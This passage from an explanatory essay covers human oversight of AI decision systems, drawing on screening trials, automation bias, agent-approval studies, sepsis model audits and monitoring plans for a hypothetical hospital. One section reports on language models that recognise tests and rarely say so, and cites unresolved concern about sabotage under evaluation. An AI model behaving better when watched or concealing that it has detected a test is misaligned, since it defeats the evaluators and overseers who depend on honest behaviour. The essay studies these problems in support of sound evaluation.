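| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
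| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, without significantly more false alarms. Some of the 76 extra cancers may not have mattered, since 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do harm.

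Interval cancers are a better test because they include cancers that screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more of them in the AI group. They found 12% fewer, with an uncertainty range of 35% fewer to 18% more. This is good evidence that the new procedure is not much worse than two radiologists, but it does not establish that the procedure prevents interval cancers.

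MASAI assigned a second radiologist to the riskiest examinations, which are not necessarily the hardest for the program to classify. Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, 7% of examinations had a score of 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. If the program had cleared those by itself, it would have eliminated about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed at most six of the 244 cancers. The trial didn't test this, so it supports letting a machine decide how much human attention a case gets only when a person reviews every case.

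All the reading took place at one centre with one AI program, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the examinations from that of marking suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women found a similar improvement in detection, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000.

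### Reviewers who follow the machine

Every radiologist in the MASAI trial had to read the images, but a doctor who gets a finished recommendation can agree without reading anything. Even doctors who read the case may follow a wrong recommendation.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician read nine written cases, based on real patients hospitalized because they could not breathe properly, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. When the AI was wrong about a condition, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction.

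Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. Their accuracy recovered only partly, not to the 62% that hiding a wrong prediction ought to restore, and they more often withheld a treatment that the patient needed. They had all confirmed beforehand that the message didn't indicate whether the patient was ill, but perhaps they still took it as a hint that the AI had found nothing. The clinicians weren't treating real patients, but the result is a warning for the hospital, where withholding care is the worse mistake. Its software should at least give the reason for deferring, such as "No estimate: blood test missing", and the hospital should find out how doctors react to that message.

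Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to do the oversight that the policies describe. The policies also create a false sense of security and let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Michigan's fraud investigations fit this description, because the state later reversed many of its own staff's findings.

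Green would instead require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan and reject it through a democratic process.

MASAI is a good example of what Green asks for, even though it may seem to refute the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. The researchers tested the people and the program together before anyone adopted the procedure. If a hospital instead buys software with an excellent accuracy record and has a doctor sign off on its output, it has evidence about the software but not about how well the doctor and the software work together.

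### Approving an agent's requests

The most detailed figures on routine approval come from programmers using Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. To find out whether users were paying attention, someone had to slip in a request they should refuse.

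In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a programming session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. We would expect this pattern from alert overload, in which people stop reading warnings because they see so many.

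An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Asking a person about every command would therefore have added very little protection beyond the automated check.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it work for longer without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But low stakes alone cannot easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were the same throughout. In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

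### Asking less often and at a better time

The evidence on alert overload supports making fewer requests, because each unnecessary one uses up attention. Claude Code now leaves most decisions to the automated check, but goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Likewise, ordinary code enforces H1′ in the hospital, so a senior doctor doesn't need to confirm that someone has read the heart tracing.

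The timing of a request for approval also matters. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. A plan shows the purpose of the work while changing course is still easy. The higher rate suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they notice dangers in them, since users may reject a plan merely because they prefer a different method.

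People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving steps to watching the agent work. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or a correction. This is useful, but it is little evidence that they would catch a rare disaster, which the operator in Tempe failed to do despite also being responsible for watching.

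*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that agents need more than a person in the loop, and describes auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering as separate practices. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that agents can act faster than people can intercept them. Monitoring in real time is of little use for such actions, so the person has to decide beforehand by setting limits, or afterwards while the action can still be reversed.

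### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who hasn't seen the machine's answer can't copy it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether there was an animal in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, all of which an AI system had deferred on. People did best when they learned that the system had deferred but not what it had predicted. However, the researchers had chosen photographs on which the system was right exactly half the time, so its predictions were no better than a coin toss. People might do worse if a more accurate prediction were hidden from them.

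Breast screening offers examples of both approaches. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader that could send an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading. MASAI's designers instead showed radiologists the risk score because they expected it to bias them in a helpful way, making them more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms about low-risk ones.

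That worked in MASAI because the scores predicted cancer well. About one in 14 women with a score of 10 had cancer, compared with one in 5,000 of those with scores of 1 to 7, so it made sense to look harder at the first group. But if the program gives a low score to an image that contains a cancer, the radiologist becomes less likely to find it. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow once radiologists regard the program as safe. An independent first judgement protects better against the program's mistakes, and it gives the hospital a continuing record of how well its doctors perform without the program.

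Such a judgement takes time, which reviewers often lack. Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. A doctor who has to argue with a bed manager every time she keeps a patient in hospital will soon keep fewer of them, even if she reads the notes carefully.

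### Eight reviews a day

The hospital's 3,000 reviews a year come to about eight a day. Of its 200 seriously ill patients, 21 fall below the 1% threshold and go home, and senior doctors review the other 179. If the doctors catch 90% of those, they miss about 18, which brings the total missed to about 39.

| Share of serious illness that reviewers catch | Misses per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
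| 100% | 21 | 5,100 |
| 90% | 39 | about 6,900 |
| 50% | 111 | about 14,100 |

Twenty-minute reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, and two-minute reviews would take 100. If the quick reviews caught only half of the serious illnesses, the hospital would save 900 hours and miss about 72 more patients. The software's accuracy would be the same in both cases, so testing the software alone would not show the difference.

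Poor reviews also change which cases are worth reviewing. A review that catches only some illnesses prevents less harm, so the threshold becomes

threshold = cost of a review ÷ (cost of a miss × share caught)

At 90% the threshold rises from 1% to about 1.1%, which hardly matters. At 50% it rises to 2%, which would give the hospital a mathematical reason to send more patients home because its doctors were not paying attention. The hospital should improve the reviews instead.

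About one in 17 of the patients sent for review is seriously ill, so the senior doctors find one roughly every two days. That should be often enough to keep them alert. But the doctors who sign off the software's "can go home" advice do so about 19 times a day, and only one in 333 of those patients is seriously ill. A doctor who always clicked "accept" would be right for more than two weeks at a time, on average.

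### From a signature to a decision

UNESCO's "final human determination" would mean something if a person had the information, time and freedom to reach a different answer from the software's. For the 3,000 reviews, the hospital could write:

- Before the software's estimate appears, the senior doctor reads the notes and test results and records "home" or "keep in", with a reason.
- If the doctor changes this decision after seeing the estimate, the record keeps both versions.
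- The hospital allows 20 minutes per review and gives the doctor no other duties during that time.
- The doctor can keep a patient in without anyone's permission, even when the department is full.
- If no senior doctor is free, the patient stays until one is.
- The hospital follows up the patients whom reviewers sent home and calculates what share of serious illnesses they caught.

The AI Act's article on oversight requires the supplier to make it possible for the doctor to reject the advice. These rules also require the hospital to make rejecting it practical. A log can record that a file was open for 20 minutes but not that anyone read it, so the rules can't guarantee that the doctor thinks, and the last rule is about results for that reason.

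The other 7,000 patients are harder to deal with. UNESCO's paragraph seems to cover them too, but giving each of them a full review would take 7,000 units and prevent at most 21 misses, which the hospital's own ratio values at only 2,100 units.

A cheaper way to get an independent judgement is to have the emergency doctor, who has already examined the patient, record her own decision before the software's advice appears. This takes a few seconds. If she would keep the patient in and the software advises discharge, the case goes to a senior doctor. If this happened in 5% of the 7,000 cases, there would be 350 extra reviews, which would be worth their cost if they prevented four of the 21 misses. In the other 6,650 cases, a doctor who had examined the patient would have decided on discharge before the software could influence her.

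## Testing whether the system meets its requirements

The hospital now has rules for its software and for its doctors, and someone has to check whether both follow them. The evidence needed depends on the kind of requirement.

| Requirement | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No advice to go home until chest pain is ruled out or a doctor has read a tracing | A check of every sequence of events the design allows, then tests on the real software |
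| Few of the patients advised to go home are seriously ill | Follow-up of enough patients |
| The same case gets the same advice | Repeated runs and reworded notes |
| Senior doctors catch the illnesses sent to them | A trial of the doctors and the software together |
| A patient can challenge the advice | An outsider who can reconstruct a decision from the log |

An average score can hide important failures. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that occasional failures can disqualify an agent even if its overall results are good. It adds that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken test set-up, so testers should read the failed cases before blaming the system.

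The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that INESIA, the French institute for evaluating AI, advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it. The hospital has to decide whether to switch the software on. If it would do so regardless of the results, it could skip the test.

### Checking every sequence of events

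Testing H1′ on prepared patient records can miss faults that appear only when events happen in a particular order, because the records do not change during the test. Engineers can look for these faults with model checking. They describe the design as a set of states and the events that lead from one to another, and a program explores every sequence the description allows. If a sequence breaks a rule, the program returns it as a counterexample.

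The care robot's late call for help, from Calinescu and colleagues, is such a counterexample. The robot took three minutes to abandon its task and the user took two more to agree, but the rule allowed only four minutes in total. Neither delay breaks the rule by itself, so an engineer who tested falls only while the robot was idle, or only with users who answered at once, would have missed the fault. The team has to change the design so that the robot drops a minor task immediately, then rerun the check. Once a design passes, other tools can translate it into code, which makes a programmer less likely to reintroduce the fault.

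The hospital's rule could fail in a similar way. Suppose a nurse ticks "chest pain ruled out", the software drafts its advice, and the check passes. Ten seconds later the nurse corrects the entry to "chest pain", but ten seconds after that the advice still appears on the doctor's screen. The software has obeyed H1′, because the record showed chest pain as ruled out when the advice was drafted. A model checker would find this sequence if somebody used it to test whether the advice can ever appear while chest pain is in the record and no doctor has read a tracing. The fix is for the software to check the record again immediately before it displays the advice.

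A proof of this kind covers every sequence in the model, which ordinary testing cannot do, since even 20 yes-or-no facts give more than a million combinations. But the proof applies only to the model, so how often the real robot notices a fall has to be estimated statistically. Calinescu and colleagues say that engineers still struggle to connect an abstract idea such as assent to what the robot's sensors register, and that the two operate on very different timescales, since consent may last for weeks while a sensor updates many times a second. De Sanctis and colleagues describe the implementation and testing of such rules as largely unexplored.

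### How many patients to follow

Suppose the software advises 300 patients to go home, the hospital follows all of them for 30 days, and none turns out to have been seriously ill. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and a higher rate would make that chance even smaller. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, zero misses in n patients gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 ÷ n.

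Three misses in 1,000 patients support the same claim. The best estimate of the miss rate is 0.3%, and the upper limit is about 0.8%, because at a rate of 0.8% the hospital would see three or fewer misses only about 5% of the time.

| Misses found | Patients needed to support a rate below 1% | Patients needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

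The small test needs only 300 patients, but good software often fails it. The hospital expects a miss rate of 0.3%, and software with that rate would miss at least one case, and so fail, 59% of the time. With 1,000 patients, the hospital could allow up to four misses and still support a rate below 1%, and the same software would pass 82% of the time. The hospital also has to fix the number of patients in advance. A supplier whose true rate was 1% would pass the small test only one time in 20, but if it could start again after every failure, it would have about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

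Losing touch with patients can ruin the calculation. If 15 of the 300 never answer the phone, the number of misses could be anything from 0 to 15, and those 15 may include the patients who died.

A low miss rate among the patients sent home is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because most patients are well. To test whether the software catches 95% of seriously ill patients, the hospital needs to try it on at least 59 such patients, with none missed. For 99% it needs 299, which is about as many seriously ill patients as it sees in a year and a half. With a threshold of 1%, the software would fail both tests, because it puts 21 of the 200 ill patients below the threshold and so catches about 90%. A supplier could truthfully advertise a miss rate of 0.3% for the same software, so the contract should specify both the miss rate among patients sent home and the share of seriously ill patients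 the software catches.

For rarer harms, the number of cases needed quickly becomes impractical. To support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need to send home 30,000 patients without a miss, which would take more than four years. Supporting the EU's indicative figure for fully automated vehicles, one death per 10 million hours, would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years, and its maker would surely have changed the software by then. For such harms, engineers have to rely more on the design, on required conditions and on making mistakes reversible.

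### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their hospital's records. They checked its alerts against which patients met standard criteria for sepsis over ten months in 2018 and 2019.

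The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It also raised alerts in 18% of all stays, or roughly 6,900. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so about seven alerts in eight were false.

Epic disputed the result. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes. The results for the hospital in the example would also depend on how it defines a "miss". The early model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so some of the model's correct alerts may have given doctors no new information.

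Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases, which makes the two versions comparable.

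| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site. But the score threshold at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. The model's developer advises against using it in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of the cases at Michigan, and if they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there, not 60%.

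The model's measured performance also depends on what the tester counts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient counts as caught if any score before the onset of sepsis is high enough. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the second version ranked patients correctly 86% of the time when counting each hospital stay once, but only 62% when counting each prediction. Counted by prediction, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses get alerts one at a time, so the per-prediction figure is the better guide to how soon they will start to ignore them.

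By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, although an outside test had shown its weaknesses four years earlier, and nothing required them to switch.

Wong and colleagues tested the model at four sites that were already using it on patients, and they warn that this can make the model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but could not because the hospitals relied on them. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

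The invented hospital has no such system yet, so it can run the software silently, recording its advice without showing it to anyone. With 7,000 patients a year below the threshold, the hospital would reach 1,000 of them in about seven and a half weeks, and follow-up would take another 30 days. But a silent test can't show how doctors respond to the advice, so the hospital would still need a trial of doctors using the software.

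### Linking the evidence to a principle

The hospital now has a model check, a follow-up study and some repeated runs, but none of these shows whether using the software is acceptable. Safety engineers combine such evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that a system will be acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's offshore industry formally adopted assurance cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. An assurance case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence.

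*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. The pattern's main claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, which the paper defines to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Separate arguments cover benefits, harms and human autonomy, and transparency supports them. Each of these three arguments produces a table of who gains or loses what, and an argument about justice then considers the tables together.

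For the hospital, part of the argument about harm might run like this:

1. The software should cause no unjustified harm.
2. One way it could do so is by advising discharge for a patient with an undetected heart attack.
3. H1′ and the 1% threshold control this hazard.
4. A model check and monthly audits support the claim that the software obeys H1′. Three misses in 1,000 patients support the claim that the threshold works.
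5. Both claims assume that next year's patients will resemble those in the test.

Anyone who doubts the conclusion can now dispute a particular step. A doctor might accept the first four steps but point out that a nursing home is about to open next door.

Porter and colleagues work through an imagined robo-taxi service that runs from a city's main station. Passengers get cheaper and easier travel, while pedestrians bear a risk of injury and appear on the taxis' cameras. The justice argument requires that no group bear risk without benefit, so pedestrians must gain something too, perhaps cleaner air, and taxi drivers who may lose their jobs must receive some benefit or compensation. An argument about safety alone would leave out the taxi drivers. If any group would still bear only risk, the developers shouldn't deploy the system. Otherwise, people from the affected groups consider how the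 benefits and risks are distributed and propose changes until all of them can accept the result.

But an orderly argument can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the conclusion depends on ten separate claims, each 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%, even though every box in the diagram looks well supported. Hazards that nobody thought of don't appear in the diagram. The supplier also usually writes the argument, and has an incentive to look for evidence that supports it.

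What counts as "acceptable" also depends heavily on who decides which objections are reasonable. Porter and colleagues worry that wealthy and powerful participants could dominate that discussion, and suggest that people reason as if they didn't know their own position in society. This is a good exercise for people willing to do it. Porter and colleagues also don't settle how to measure harms such as anxiety or loss of privacy, or how much of them is tolerable. They haven't yet tried the pattern on a real system, and they warn against using it as a checklist.

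The hospital could reduce these problems by paying someone outside the project to argue the opposite case. That person would look for patients the test left out and for hazards missing from the list, and the hospital would publish the objections it couldn't answer.

### What a test before release can miss

The assumption in step 5 is often the weakest. The four health systems that tested Epic's model were in the same country and used the same software, but they still needed thresholds that differed by a factor of more than two. A hospital's own patients also change, for example in a flu season or when a nearby clinic closes, and a test result becomes less relevant as new patients replace those in the test.

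Language models pose a further difficulty because they may recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic reports little about how, or how much, the awareness changed those choices. The complaint is fair, since a model might behave better than usual in a test, or might take a risk because it believes that nobody can get hurt.

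A model's output seldom shows that it has detected a test, so reading the output is an unreliable way to find out. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI also found that two other Anthropic models didn't spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they had detected the test.

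If a model never breaks a rule in 300 staged cases, its rate of violations in staged cases is probably below 1%. That estimate applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators have to allow for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically. They also argue that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, can help evaluators design better tests.

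A silent test largely avoids this problem for the discharge software. The software reads real records from the live feed, and its input is the same whether or not a doctor will see the advice, so nothing in the input reveals the test. An agent that can order medicines is harder to test, because testers can't let it make mistakes on real patients. They have to build a simulation, and details such as a patient called "Test Patient 4" can reveal that it isn't real. Testers can measure how much such clues change the agent's behaviour by running each case twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the agent broke a rule in 1 of 200 obvious cases and 9 of 200 disguised ones, they would know not to rely on the first figure.

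### Monitoring the system in use

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest article on the OECD's AI website, recommends testing throughout a system's life because results from controlled settings often don't predict real-world performance. It also calls for qualified examiners, tests that balance common standards with local needs, different tests for companies that build models and those that use them, and input from many countries and groups. Eleven jurisdictions have followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. The US government has voluntary agreements with five leading developers to test their models before release, and Korea and Singapore have jointly tested whether AI agents leak data. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of such institutes, has published step-by-step advice for independent evaluators, starting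 with choosing objectives.

Those institutes mostly test general models. They won't test one hospital's discharge software on its own patients, and the article doesn't say how many cases are enough or what result should stop a system. The hospital has to settle that itself, preferably before it switches the software on, since a department that has come to depend on the software will find reasons to keep it. An illustrative plan might look like this:

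| What to track | When the hospital knows | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown in breach of H1′ | The same day | One case: suspend |
| Share of patients advised to go home | Every week | A change of 10 percentage points: investigate, and suspend if nobody can explain it |
| Advice on 200 stored records | Every month and before each update | Different advice on more than four: investigate before continuing |
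| Serious illness within 30 days among patients advised to go home | About six weeks after each quarter | 12 cases in a quarter: suspend |
| Share of serious illnesses that reviewers catch | About six weeks after each quarter | Below 80%: give reviewers more time or fewer cases |

A single breach of H1′ proves that something is broken, because a working check never lets one through. But the hospital expects about five misses per quarter even if nothing is wrong. Chance alone would produce 12 or more in only about one quarter in 130. The count would reach 12 in 86% of quarters if the true rate tripled, but in only 36% if it doubled, so the hospital should also look at the total for the year. A yearly limit of 32 misses would catch a doubling about 95% of the time and cause a false alarm in about one year in 65.

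Misses take weeks to appear, so the weekly share of patients advised to go home serves as an early warning. The department sees about 190 patients a week, and at that volume a 10-point change would happen by chance less than once in five years. A sudden jump more likely means that a data feed has broken or the supplier has changed something.

Frequent updates make each version's miss rate hard to measure. If the supplier releases a new version every six weeks, each will advise only about 800 patients to go home before the next replaces it, which is too few. The hospital can run each new version on last year's records, whose outcomes it already knows, and review every case in which the advice changes. The supplier must not train the software on those records, or the comparison will be worthless.

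When the hospital suspends the software, patients go through the department as they did before it was introduced, and senior doctors may suddenly have far more cases. The hospital should practise working without it for a day or two each year. It also needs a named person who can order the suspension without asking the supplier, and a rule that the software returns only after someone has found the cause of the problem and repeated the relevant test.

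### Logs that let a person challenge a decision

Suppose a man goes home at 15:00 and has a heart attack that night, and his daughter asks why. A log that says "risk 0.7%, advice accepted" gives her nothing to argue with. To answer her, the hospital would need to have recorded:

- the facts the software used, as they stood at the time, with the source and time of each
- the version of the software, the estimate and the threshold
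- the result of each context check, including any that someone overrode
- exactly what appeared on the doctor's screen, and when
- the doctor's own decision before seeing the advice, the final decision and the reasons for it

The log must keep a copy of the facts, because staff may later correct the record. From that copy, the daughter might discover that the tracing belonged to another patient, or that the blood test predated the pain. If the software uses a language model, the hospital should also store the model's settings and the exact text it received, so that an auditor can run the case again, which is better than relying on the model's own explanation.

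The hospital can test its logs too. Every quarter, someone from another department could pick ten cases and try to work out from the logs why each patient went home. If she can't do it for two of them, those patients' families couldn't either.

A challenge is most useful while it can still help the patient. Everyone who goes home should therefore get a plain note stating that software contributed to the decision, listing the main facts it relied on, and giving the number of a doctor who can call them back in. A patient who reported chest pain but reads "no chest pain reported" can correct the file that evening. To let patients challenge a decision when they learn of a missed illness only a year later, the hospital would have to keep its logs well beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum.
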